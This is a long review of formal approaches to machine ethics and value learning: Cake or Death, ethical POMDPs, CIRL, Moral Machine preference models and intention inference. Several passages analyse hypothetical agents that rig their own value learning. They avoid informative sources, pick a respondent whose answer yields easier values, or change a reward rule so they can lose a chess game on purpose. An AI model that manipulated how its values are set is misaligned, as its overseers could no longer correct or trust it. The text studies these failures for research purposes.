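When an agent updates by Bayes' rule, the expected probability of a hypothesis after an observation equals its present probability. The care robot's alarm, for instance, can raise or lower the probability of distress, but the average of the two results, weighted by how often each occurs, is still the prior of 0.1. Armstrong's remedy is to require the same of the probabilities of the utility functions, whatever the agent does. He calls this conservation of expected ethics. Under this condition, an agent that is certain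 it would hear "cake" must already be certain that cake is right, and killing then scores zero.

The condition turns out to be too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. At even odds it will make three of the easy thing, with an expected utility of 1.5. Now a reliable source is about to tell it that the moral option is the hard one. Once it has heard that, it will make one of the hard thing, worth 1, so it has a reason to avoid the source. Yet by symmetry the overall probability that cake is right is 0.5 before and after, and the condition holds. The statement changes the probability that cake is right *given that cake is easy*, which falls from 0.5 to zero. Armstrong therefore requires the expected probability to stay fixed conditional on any fact *h*:

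E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

He did not know how to build an agent that meets this requirement, and thought the requirement might be too strict to be useful. He instead proposed an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When the agent switches from utility function *u* to *v*, a correction subtracts the utility it now expects from *v* and adds what it would have expected if it had kept *u*. The agent neither gains nor loses by switching, so it has no motive to prevent the switch or cause it. For the same reason, it has no motive to find out what is right. It would also sacrifice any amount of what it will value after the switch for a tiny gain before it.

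### Making the right function part of the hidden state

*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) avoids both faults with a standard model. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by experience to earn reward, and it usually represents their problem as a Markov decision process. The paper uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) and puts the true ethical utility function into its hidden state. The function stays fixed, and what people tell the agent is an observation whose probability depends on that function.

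Abel and colleagues' version of Cake or Death has three states: "cake" (baking is right), "death" (killing is right) and "end". The agent can bake, kill or ask. Baking in the cake state gives a reward of 1, killing in the death state gives 3, and everything else gives 0. Asking always produces the true answer and doesn't change the state, while baking or killing leads to the end. Abel and colleagues compare three policies by direct calculation and name no solver, though they released code for the problem. If cake and death are equally likely at the start, the expected reward is 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once, and 2 for asking and then following the answer, so the best policy is to ask.

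The agent no longer gains by avoiding information, because information changes its belief about the state but never its reward function. A cake baked in the cake state earns 1 whether the agent does the calculation before or after hearing the answer.

Nor can the agent foresee an answer without learning from it. If *b* is its belief, the probability of hearing "cake" is

b(cake) × 1 + b(death) × 0 = b(cake)

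so an agent that is certain to hear "cake" is already certain that cake is right. Armstrong's case of the hard and easy options goes the same way once the state also records which option is easy. An agent sure that a truthful source will call the moral option the hard one has already ruled out the states in which it is easy. It expects a utility of 1 whether or not it listens. If it does not know which of the two things the source will say, listening is worth 2, the average of 1 and 3, against 1.5 for not listening. All this follows from the general result that a free observation can never lower expected utility in a POMDP.

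A commenter on *Cake, or death!* had suggested much the same fix. If a "world" specifies what would happen under every strategy open to the agent, it already includes the answer the programmer would give if asked, so the agent cannot avoid that answer by not asking.

The agent may not ask if asking delays or reduces its reward. The reward after a question arrives one step later, so with a discount factor of γ asking is worth 2γ, which exceeds the 1.5 for killing at once only if γ is above 0.75. Abel and colleagues give no value for γ. A direct penalty for asking has a similar effect. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that killing is right and the penalty is 0.2. Killing at once scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and asking scores 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.2 = 2.6. The agent therefore kills three people without asking, although the answer might have saved them.

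One reason is that killing when cake is right earns a reward of zero, which is no worse than the reward for baking a cake nobody needed. If three wrongful deaths scored −30, killing at once would have an expected value of −0.3 and the agent would ask first. The POMDP removes the incentive to stay ignorant, but how carefully the agent checks depends on how low its possible mistakes score, and the designer still enters those scores by hand.

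### The Burning Room

The second experiment of Abel and colleagues is closer to a situation a household robot might face. A person asks a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot does not know whether the person values the object more than the robot. It could be a can of soda, worth less than the robot, or a beloved pet, worth more. The short route goes through the fire, if there is one, and the fire destroys the robot with probability 0.7. The long route avoids the fire but takes longer, and with probability 0.05 the object burns before the robot gets there.

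The state consists of five yes-or-no variables: whether there is a fire, whether the fire has destroyed the robot, whether it has destroyed the object, whether the person values the robot more than the object, and whether the object has reached safety. The robot receives a reward of 10 for bringing the object out by the short route and 6 by the long one. Losing the object gives a reward of −10. Losing the robot gives −20 if the person values it more than the object and −5 otherwise. The robot can also ask the person which they value more, which gives −0.5 and always gets a true answer.

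If there is no fire, the robot takes the short route for a reward of 10. For a room on fire, Abel and colleagues give these values:

| Policy | Person values the robot more | Person values the object more |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Short route | −11 | 6.5 |
| Ask, then choose | −0.5 + 5.7γ | −0.5 + 6.5γ |

They conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask first, then take the short route if the person values the object more and the long one otherwise. They do not state the robot's initial belief, but if both answers are equally likely, asking first is not the best policy under their own values. Without discounting, asking has an expected utility of (5.2 + 6.0) / 2 = 5.6, slightly less than the 5.7 for taking the long route at once. Learning that the person values the object more improves the result by 0.8, but this happens only half the time, so the information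 adds 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 penalty for asking. Asking is the best policy only when the probability that the person values the object more is between about 0.63 and 0.97.

The entries in the table also follow different rules. The −11 is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20), which assumes that a robot lost in the fire does not deliver the object. The 6.5 is 10 − 0.7 × 5, which assumes that the object is delivered even if the robot is lost. If the first rule applied to both entries, the 6.5 would become −0.5. The long route would then be best whatever the person wanted, so the robot would never have a reason to ask. The 5.7 is 0.95 × 6, which leaves out the penalty for losing the object. With the penalty, the long route is worth 5.2.

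The conclusion holds on one consistent reading, in which the penalty counts and the object always gets out by the short route. At even odds, asking is then worth 5.35 and the long route 5.2, so the robot should ask, provided that γ is above about 0.97. These slips do not affect the case for the formalism, but they show how narrow the margins can be, since whether the robot asks depends on whether it can still deliver the object while burning.

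Abel and colleagues argue that an agent of this kind would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong, because the expected harm would outweigh the value of what it learned. This is right as long as the agent already thinks it likely enough that the experiments are wrong. An agent nearly certain that they were harmless would give the possible harm very little weight.

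### Whose answer counts

In both experiments, asking reveals with certainty which utility function is right. *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, a later blog post, makes the answer depend on whom the agent asks. The world contains a hundred people like Happy Harry, who says "cake", and one Gory Gertrude, who says "death". If any one person's answer determines the agent's values, the agent can choose its values by choosing whom to ask. To maximise expected utility, it should ask Gertrude, because killing many people is easier than providing many cakes.

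In a POMDP, the designer has to specify how probable each person's answer is under each utility function. If Gertrude would say "death" whichever utility function was right, her answer is not evidence, and the agent should not change its belief. This prevents the manipulation, but only because the designer has already decided how far to trust Gertrude and Harry, which is a large part of the moral problem.

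*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) generalises this with two definitions. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on background facts about the environment, so that learning it is Bayesian updating about those facts. The ethical POMDP fits this definition. A process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the expected reward function, a condition much like conservation of expected ethics.

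An unriggable process can still go wrong. In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to earn a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it earns the reward if the other side wins. Under either rule, white and black are equally likely to be the colour that must win for the agent to be rewarded, so the process is unriggable. The agent still changes the rule, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

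Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid. An agent is unsure whether to pursue money, worth 10 if banking is the right career, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if medicine is. It can walk to its mother or father and ask, but every step reduces its reward by 0.1. In one set-up, both parents would answer "doctor", and the agent already knows this from its model of the world. An agent whose reward function changes only when it actually asks goes straight for the money without visiting either parent, for a nominal value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, it gets −0.1. Another agent treats the right career as the one its mother would name if asked. It knows what she would say, so it walks directly to the stethoscope and gets 0.9.

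The first of these agents has the fault that Armstrong found in 2015, although Armstrong and colleagues describe both agents as acting in a POMDP with three belief states: certain of banking, certain of medicine, or undecided. Writing a problem as a POMDP therefore does not by itself prevent the fault. The agent of Abel and colleagues avoids it because its belief comes from applying Bayes' rule to a fixed fact, so the belief already includes everything the agent knows about the coming answer.

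Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so that protection requires designers to settle a great deal in advance. This is a problem for ethics, because designers turn to learning when they are unsure what is right, yet they must list every candidate utility function, and what would count as evidence for each, before the machine starts. If they leave a function out, updating by Bayes' rule will never give it any probability.

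### Assistance games

In the ethical POMDP, the person who answers is part of the environment, like the care robot's alarm. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the person as a second player. Inverse reinforcement learning infers someone's reward function from their behaviour, assuming the behaviour is close to optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with using it to give a robot its goals. First, a robot that adopted the reward function of a person who wants coffee would want coffee itself. Second, making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it, because a good teacher would stop to explain the buttons and show where the spare beans are.

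Their alternative, also called an assistance game, is a Markov model in which two players, a human and a robot, receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The reward depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants and is known only to the human. The robot always tries to earn the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns θ, much as the agent in Cake or Death always pursues the true ethical function.

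Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies amounts to solving a single POMDP whose hidden states are the combinations of world state and θ. The robot can act optimally knowing only the current state and its belief about θ.

An example in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" shows why the human will want to teach the robot. A person first makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that saw two staples would conclude that she cared mainly about staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot then makes 50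 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

In the best joint plan, the person makes one of each item whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. At the lower limit, 92 staples made by her and the robot together are worth exactly as much as 51 items of each kind. The person teaches and the robot learns because they share a reward, although nobody has programmed either to do so.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that inferred a reward function from a path steered across a grid by a simulated human, then acted on it alone. Across 500 sampled sets of reward parameters, the robot did better when the human chose the path to inform it than when the human chose the path only to collect reward. This is because a path that heads straight for the best square and stays there reveals little about the rest of the grid.

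These results assume that the human and the robot can agree on their policies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible. Without that agreement, a robot may mistake a clumsy action for a deliberate hint, or miss a real one. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. It also cuts the complexity of the calculation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human knows everything relevant.

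θ plays the same mathematical role as the true ethical utility function, but it represents only what one person wants, so a robot that plays the game perfectly with a cruel person will be effective at cruelty. The Burning Room has the same problem, because its hidden variable is whether the owner prefers the robot or the object. Abel and colleagues recognise the problem of who should teach the machine. They suggest either making one person responsible for teaching it and for what it does, or having it maximise some combination of many people's preferences, but they develop neither idea.

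### Whether maximising expected reward makes a policy moral

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, question whether the agent in Cake or Death learns to behave morally at all. They draw on metanormative theory, which studies what moral, prudential and other standards have in common. An action is right or wrong relative to a standard, so the same action can be right by the standard of self-interest but morally wrong. In reinforcement learning, the reward function supplies the standard. Knoks and Slavkovik credit Abel and colleagues with a reward function explicitly meant to represent morality, which at least makes it meaningful to call a policy moral or immoral.

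They mainly object that the policy is moral only incidentally. The agent asks first because asking maximises expected reward, which in their view has little to do with whether a policy is morally right. They add that asking is only one of the morally optimal policies. If death is right, killing at once earns the same 3 as asking first. They also find the example's moral theory very odd, since it implies that killing three people is the best action in one state. They compare the example to one in which an agent is unsure whether it is rational to eat nutritious food or to commit suicide, and sensibly asks before doing either.

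Abel and colleagues have a good reply to the main complaint. The reward in their model is the moral reward, and the expectation comes in only because the agent does not know which state it is in. Cloos answered the omniscience objection in a similar way, by separating the criterion of right action from the procedure for choosing an action. Killing at once is optimal if death is right, but an agent that does not know this cannot choose the policy for that reason. Of the three policies, only asking earns the maximum in both states, 1 if cake is right and 3 if death is. Asking is therefore morally optimal by either function and has the highest expected reward whatever the agent believes, which is why the agent chooses it.

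This reply depends on information being free and perfect. In the Burning Room, asking lowers the reward by 0.5, so in each state the robot would do better with some policy that does not ask, but it cannot tell which one. It has to weigh a better result in one state against a worse result in the other, and maximising the expected reward is only one way to do that. The agent that was 90 per cent sure death was the right choice, and killed without asking, maximised expected moral reward, but most people would still call it reckless.

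Knoks and Slavkovik are right to the extent that maximising expected moral reward needs a moral defence of its own. A defender of the rule can say that the reward table was at fault because it left out the harm of wrongful killing, and that a figure of −30 would have corrected it. But adjusting the table until the rule gives acceptable answers does not show that the rule is right. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not show this either, because the utilities they yield need not measure how morally good the outcomes are.

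The death state in this odd example can stand for a view that the agent has not yet ruled out, a reading that Knoks and Slavkovik allow. A designer who was certain that killing is wrong would give that state a probability of zero, and the agent would bake without asking. The calculation works the same way whether the two candidate utility functions are decent or monstrous.

Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that a single number can represent moral reasons, because promises and harms are different kinds of consideration and may not simply be added together. The Burning Room addresses a small part of this objection. Its reward has separate entries for the lost object, the lost robot and the slower route, which a robot could cite to explain its choice. But it still adds them at fixed rates, which Abel and colleagues chose themselves. For real applications, they propose that the machine learn the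 ethical utility function from people's demonstrations, feedback and instructions.

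## Estimating moral utilities from people's judgements

One way to learn an ethical utility function from people is to ask them to choose between outcomes, then work out which utilities would explain their answers. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2018) does this with data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone. By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people.

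A session has 13 dilemmas with two options each. In one, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians crossing against the light, or swerve and kill its passengers, a child and two adults. The dilemmas use twenty kinds of character, including doctors, criminals, pregnant women and cats. Kim and colleagues wanted to infer a person's values from a single session.

### From a dilemma to a probability

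The model starts with a list of who survives under each option, written as a vector Θ with 24 entries for the characters and for facts such as whether they are crossing on red. A matrix A, made up of zeros and ones, converts this into counts of 18 abstract features. If an old man and an old woman survive, for example, "elderly" gets a 2 and "female" a 1. Each person has a weight for every feature, and the utility of an outcome is the weighted sum:

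u(Θ) = w · AΘ

The difference in utility between the two options then gives the probability that the person will choose to swerve:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U)), where U = u(swerve) − u(stay)

Suppose there are only two features, "person" and "child", and someone gives them weights of 0.8 and 1.2 (both invented). If the car stays on course, one child survives. If it swerves, two adults survive. The child counts under both features, so staying has a utility of 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0, and swerving has 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Subtracting the utility of staying from that of swerving gives −0.4, so the probability of swerving is 1 / (1 + e^0.4), or 0.40. The model therefore predicts that this person will save the child in about six out of ten such dilemmas. If her weight for "child" were 0.3, staying would have a utility of 1.1 and the probability of swerving would be 0.62.

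Doubling both original weights would not change which option she prefers, but it would reduce the probability of swerving from 0.40 to 0.31. We therefore cannot tell from her choices whether large weights mean that she cares a great deal or only that she answers very consistently.

### What the group adds

Eight or thirteen answers are too few to pin down 18 weights. Someone whose dilemmas never included a doctor has revealed nothing about how she values doctors. Kim and colleagues therefore treat each person as a member of a group, such as a country, and assume that individual weights follow a normal distribution around the group's average:

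wᵢ ~ Normal(w^g, Σ^g)

The covariance matrix Σ^g describes how much members differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. People who value infants highly, for instance, probably also value pregnant women highly. The group's average and covariance are unknown too, so they have priors of their own, and Bayes' rule estimates everything at once:

P(w, w^g, Σ^g | answers) ∝ P(answers | w) × P(w | w^g, Σ^g) × P(w^g) × P(Σ^g)

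This is a hierarchical Bayesian model. Its Bayesian network has arrows from the group's parameters to each person's weights, and from those weights to that person's answers.

An invented example shows why information about the group helps. A woman faces three dilemmas between one child and one adult, and saves the child each time. The best estimate of her weight for "child" from her answers alone is infinite, because a larger weight always makes those answers more probable. Suppose, however, that her group has an average weight of 1, with a variance of 1. Her most probable weight is then 1.53, which gives an 82 per cent chance that she will save the child next time. With a prior centred on zero, which ignores the group, the figures would be 0.88 and 71 per cent. If the weights for children and pregnant women have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, her estimated weight for pregnant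 women is 0.42 above the group's average, even though none of her dilemmas included a pregnant woman.

The group has the opposite effect on people with unusual values. A man in the same group who saved the adult all three times would get a weight of −0.29, so the model would still give him a 43 per cent chance of saving the child next.

Because the weights can take any value, designers do not have to list candidate utility functions one by one, as they did for the agent in Cake or Death. They still have to choose the features, and a consideration without a feature cannot receive a weight. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, found that people seem to judge each other's values in a similarly graded way. Their participants played games about dividing money and predicted how others would divide it. A Bayesian model with a continuous distribution over the other person's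 utility parameters matched these predictions better than over 15,000 models that sorted people into types.

### How well such models predict

Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers of 10,000 randomly chosen respondents, 130,000 decisions in all. They fitted the model to the first eight answers from samples of between 4 and 128 people, and predicted the other five answers from each person. They compared it with three simpler models:

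| Model | What the weights apply to | Whose weights they are |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Characters and other raw facts | One set for everyone |
| Benchmark 2 | Abstract features | One set for everyone |
| Benchmark 3 | Abstract features | A separate set for each person, with no group |
| Hierarchical model | Abstract features | A set for each person, linked through the group |

Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies in a chart and give no percentages in the text. The hierarchical model became steadily more accurate as the sample grew. Benchmark 3 did not improve, because it cannot use one person's answers to learn about another. The test treated each random sample as a single group, so it supports pooling people's answers but does not show that countries are the right groups.

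*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) models about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions with one set of weights for everyone. A model that valued all characters equally predicted 57.1 per cent of new answers correctly. Giving each kind of character its own utility raised this to 73.2 per cent, and adding weights for swerving and for crossing illegally raised it to 76.3 per cent. A neural network, which could combine the same facts in any way, reached 77.4 per cent, so the weighted sum seems to lose little accuracy.

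The model's errors are more worrying than its average accuracy suggests. In one dilemma the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and it can swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. About 78 per cent of respondents saved the woman. The model with 76.3 per cent accuracy predicted only 41 per cent, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in utility between the woman and the cat. A car that maximised these utilities would kill the woman. Agrawal and colleagues responded by adding variables for six types of dilemma, including humans against animals, but this raised overall accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. Overall accuracy counts every wrong prediction equally, so it barely reflects mistakes of this kind.

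### Different priors, and moral theories as priors

When each person gives few answers, the priors have a large influence on the estimates. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, suspected that Kim and colleagues had chosen theirs mainly for convenience. Sivill also doubted whether visitors to a game-like website took the questions seriously, and instead used a German laboratory study in which 201 people drove through dilemmas in virtual reality. The rebuilt model had six features and predicted 82 per cent of the answers it was tested on. Sivill then changed three assumptions:

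- **Correlations between weights.** Kim and colleagues used a prior that mildly favours weak correlations (an LKJ distribution with η = 2). Accuracy was highest with η = 1, which favours no correlation matrix over any other.
- **Differences between people.** In place of a narrow normal prior on the standard deviations, Sivill used a half-Cauchy distribution, which allows them to be large. This improved accuracy significantly.
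- **Extreme values.** A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom replaced the normal distribution for the weights, so that people far from the average became less improbable. Combining the changes gave the best result on any one split of the data, but the half-Cauchy prior alone gave the most consistent results.

The second change matters most for people with unusual values. If the variance in the invented group were 4 instead of 1, the man who always saved the adult would get a weight of −1.39, and his predicted chance of saving the child would drop from 43 to 20 per cent.

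Sivill also tried to bring moral theory into the model. The weighted sum itself stands for utilitarianism. For deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, Sivill used a questionnaire from the German study. Participants had rated their agreement with general statements on a scale from one to seven, such as "Protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others." These ratings, written φᵢ, shift the centre of each person's prior:

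wᵢ ~ Normal((w^g + φᵢ) / 2, Σ^g)

Accuracy rose to 85.5 per cent, Sivill's best result, but varied a lot between splits of the data. Sivill concludes that people differ in how far they rely on deontological rules.

This prior probably doesn't represent deontology. The rating changes a weight, which enough lives on the other side can outweigh, whereas an absolute duty would hold however many lives were at stake. The weighted sum isn't necessarily utilitarian either, since it can also describe someone who values executives above homeless people. The formula also averages ratings of up to seven with weights on a different scale, and Sivill describes no conversion. The result does show that people's general moral opinions help to predict their choices, which is useful, but it doesn't test the two moral theories.

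A more basic difficulty with using a moral theory as a prior here is that a prior on someone's weights is a belief about what that person values. Centring it on utilitarianism therefore means guessing that she is a utilitarian. If her answers suggest she isn't, Bayes' rule will move the estimate away from the theory, as it should. A designer who wants the machine to follow a theory whatever her answers are has to build it into the utility function or the permitted actions.

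Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, also use people's own statements as a prior, but let them correct the model directly. A language model lists reasons for and against the options in a set of moral dilemmas and condenses them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy. After each choice, a participant sees in plain words what the model would infer from it, and can remove or change the inference. The corrections set the centre θ̄ of a normal prior, and the estimated weights θ minimise

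−log P(choices | θ) + (λ/2)|θ|² + (μ/2)|θ − θ̄|²

A larger μ gives the corrections more influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues first rescale the corrections to match the estimates from choices, which is the step missing from Sivill's formula. In an experiment with 450 people, restricting the weights to the named dimensions improved predictions of new choices, and using the corrections as well improved them further.

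### What a forced choice leaves out

Kim and colleagues found that 1,727 American respondents took longer over dilemmas where the model's predicted probability of swerving was near one half. They take this as evidence that the model captures how people decide, and suggest that respondents are slow when they are indifferent between the options.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference from conflict. A person asked whether a trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag has no reason to prefer either. If the choice is between her mother and a thousand strangers, she has strong reasons on both sides and may be unable to decide. A weighted sum can give each option a probability of one half in both cases, but a machine that tossed a coin would be acceptable only in the first. In simulations, letting people say they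 were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

Flanigan and Si also point out that some moral priorities apply to a whole policy. For example, someone may want a car's decisions, taken together, not to harm a protected group disproportionately. Whether a decision in one dilemma fits this priority depends on the car's decisions in all the others, so a choice between two groups of pedestrians cannot express it. They show that a standard model can miss the priority completely, no matter how many such choices it is fitted to.

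### From predicting judgements to guiding a machine

The published abstract of Kim and colleagues' paper describes a model for building moral autonomous vehicles, whose trade-offs should reflect the ones people make. They argue for this partly on practical grounds, citing research which suggests that the public will not widely adopt self-driving cars without human moral values. This is a reason to find out what people think, but it does not show that they are right. The fitting procedure cannot show that either, because it keeps whatever weights predict people's answers. If most respondents would sacrifice a homeless person to save an executive, an accurate model will learn to do the same. *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles* (Kim, 2018) describes inferring people's "preferences and biases", but the formulas do not separate the two.

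The theory that Kim and colleagues built on distinguishes learning what others value from adopting it. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents the theory, and *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes simulations of it. A simulated child infers the weights of the people around it, then forms its own by averaging the weights of those it is attached to, such as a caregiver or a moral exemplar. It also adjusts its principles to make them consistent with its attachments. A child surrounded by people who favour their own group can come to value everyone more equally after forming an attachment to an outsider. Kim and colleagues kept the inference but left out the adoption, which a designer would have to justify. They say that a machine should recognise when people's choices come from mistakes or "socially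 inappropriate moral values", but this requires a standard other than the choices themselves.

Sivill reports two opposing views on whether a machine should copy people's moral judgements. Critics say it should not, because people are not good examples of ethical conduct. Defenders reply that ethics is a human construct and makes sense only within human conduct. This reply is insufficient because, even if people created ethics, their quick answers to a quiz can conflict with principles they would endorse on reflection. Sivill thinks such a model needs at least a safeguard against using protected attributes such as age. In the German data, people gave more weight to the young than to the old. Sivill suggests using the models to detect biases like this in people or software, which requires an accurate description of their judgements.

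Another defence, which the online magazine The Outline attributed to researchers at Duke University, is that a machine combining many people's moral views might be morally better than any individual. This is plausible when people's errors are independent, because independent errors tend to cancel out. But averaging does not remove a prejudice that most respondents share, or a bias in who visits the website.

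Kim and colleagues also leave open how to combine different people's utilities, which can change the decision. Suppose the utility of swerving minus that of staying is 0.5, 0.5 and −2 for three people. Two prefer to swerve, but the average is −0.33, so a car that followed the average weights would stay on course. The third person may not care more than the others but only answer more consistently, and the model cannot distinguish the two. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) avoids this problem by treating 137 countries as voters. It fits 24 weights to each country's Moral Machine answers by maximum likelihood, without a group prior, and uses only which outcome each country prefers. Voting prevents consistent answers from counting extra, but the result can still reflect a prejudice shared by the majority.

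Some recent work treats average opinion as the target anyway. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a language model's alignment by how close its choices come to average human preferences on nine factors, including sex and social status. If people on average favour those of higher status, a model that ignores status will score as less aligned. By contrast, *Goodness behind a wheel* describes "hybrid" proposals that combine lay intuitions with expert judgement. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025) draws on moral psychology and biomedical ethics to select attributes such as physical harm, psychological damage and legality, then estimates their weights from the choices of 89 people. Experts can keep sex or wealth off such a list, but then whoever draws up the list makes part of the moral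 decision.

A designer who accepts the public's choices as authoritative still lacks the utilities needed for a machine that maximises expected utility. Respondents to the Moral Machine know exactly who will die, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities come from preferences between gambles. In the two-feature example, a surviving child has a utility of 2.0 and a surviving adult 0.8. A car using these numbers would give up a certain rescue of the adult for a 50 per cent chance of saving the child, because 0.5 × 2.0 is more than 0.8. The woman with these weights might well refuse that gamble, but the designer could not have learned this from her answers.

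## Representing intention, blame and harm in graphical models

The utilities in the previous sections mostly describe what happens to people, such as who survives, who falls ill or who gets a cake. People also care how an outcome comes about. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one man. Most people think the bystander may throw the switch. In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main line ahead of the five, and the trolley would still hit them if the collision with the man didn't stop it. Throwing the switch saves five people and kills one in both cases, so a utility function that counts only lives treats the cases alike. Yet people judge throwing the switch to be less permissible in the loop.

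The usual explanation is that in the loop case the bystander uses the man to stop the trolley, whereas in the original case his death is a side effect. In their review *Mental states*, Kupfer et al. (2026) describe inferences about the wrongdoer's own mind as the most direct and best-studied way in which beliefs about mental states shape moral judgements. To respect the difference between the two cases, a machine would need to represent what an agent intends.

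### Intention in an influence diagram

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, found a way to read intentions off an influence diagram like the care robot's. They solve the diagram for its best policy σ\*, delete some nodes, and solve it again. If the best policy changes, the agent was acting partly for the sake of what those nodes represent. If it stays the same, they represent side effects. More exactly, the agent intends a set of nodes if:

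- each node has the value that the agent foresees under σ\*;
- deleting the set changes the best policy;
- deleting any smaller part of the set would not change it.

In the original trolley problem, saving the five people is worth 5, the man's death is worth −1, and throwing the switch has a tiny cost, so the agent won't throw it without a reason. Deleting the nodes for the man removes the −1, and the agent still throws the switch. The agent no longer throws it if the nodes for the five are deleted, because that removes the only gain. The agent therefore intends to save the five and merely foresees the man's death.

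The diagram for the loop case has an extra arrow, because whether the trolley reaches the five depends on whether it hits the man. Without the collision, the agent would have no reason to throw the switch, so it intends to hit him. By the same test, the agent doesn't intend to kill him, since the trolley would stop even if he survived.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also devised a layout with two switches. One man is on the main track and five people are on the side track, but a second switch can divert the trolley from the side track to an empty siding before it reaches them. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, which looks seriously wrong unless the agent also plans to throw the second. If the agent does, the intention covers the whole policy, including the second throw, so the agent intends to save all six.

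The method assumes that the agent foresees a single outcome, the one with the highest product of utility and probability under its policy. A robot would need a different rule when all its options are bad. Of two equally bad outcomes, the agent would foresee the less likely one, because multiplying a negative utility by a smaller probability gives a number closer to zero.

### Inferring what someone intended

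An observer usually doesn't know the agent's utilities, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the observer a prior over them and update it by Bayes' rule. The prior allows for agents who want as many deaths as possible, and for agents who follow a norm of valuing a brother above strangers. Their program draws a set of utilities from the prior, solves the resulting diagram, and keeps the draw if the solution matches what the agent did. The share of kept draws that contain a given intention estimates the probability that the agent had it.

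A simplified version of the model shows how this works. Suppose that 15 per cent of agents want as many deaths as possible and the rest want as few as possible. Each agent's valuation of each group also varies at random, following an exponential distribution. Then an agent who wants to save lives throws the switch with probability 5/6 if five people are on the main track and one is on the side track, and with probability 1/6 if the numbers are reversed. For an agent who wants deaths, the two figures swap places. The probability that someone who threw the switch meant to kill is therefore:

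- five on the main track, one on the side: (0.15 × 1/6) / (0.15 × 1/6 + 0.85 × 5/6) = 0.03
- one on the main track, five on the side: (0.15 × 5/6) / (0.15 × 5/6 + 0.85 × 1/6) = 0.47

The model converts the probability *p* of intended harm into a prediction about permissibility using the function 1 / (1 + e^(−7(0.3 − p))). This gives 0.87 in the first case and 0.23 in the second. The full model gives this figure a weight of 0.8 and adds a similar function of the net number of lives saved, with a weight of 0.2.

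In the experiment, 100 people read about a man called Hank who had thrown the switch. There were eleven set-ups, with one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on each track. Participants said whether the action was permissible, whether Hank acted to kill the people on the side track, and whether he acted to spare those on the main track. They also rated whether he believed that all lives count equally or that only loved ones matter. They found the action more permissible the more lives it saved on balance, and less permissible if it killed the brother. In every set-up, they were more willing to believe that Hank meant to save than that he meant to kill.

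The model's predictions correlated with participants' average answers at 0.97. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had fitted its five main parameters to the same answers, though a version with three parameters still reached 0.95. A bigger limitation is that all eleven set-ups used the plain side track, where the death is never a means of saving anyone. The experiment therefore supports the account of how people infer motives, but the evidence for the distinction between means and side effects comes from earlier studies of the loop. The experiment did not include the layout with two switches.

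The inference would be unnecessary for a machine's own choices, because the designer already knows the machine's utilities. The designer could run the deletion test on the machine's diagram and reject any policy under which the machine intends a harm. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model people's judgements but do not build such a machine.

### Structural causal models

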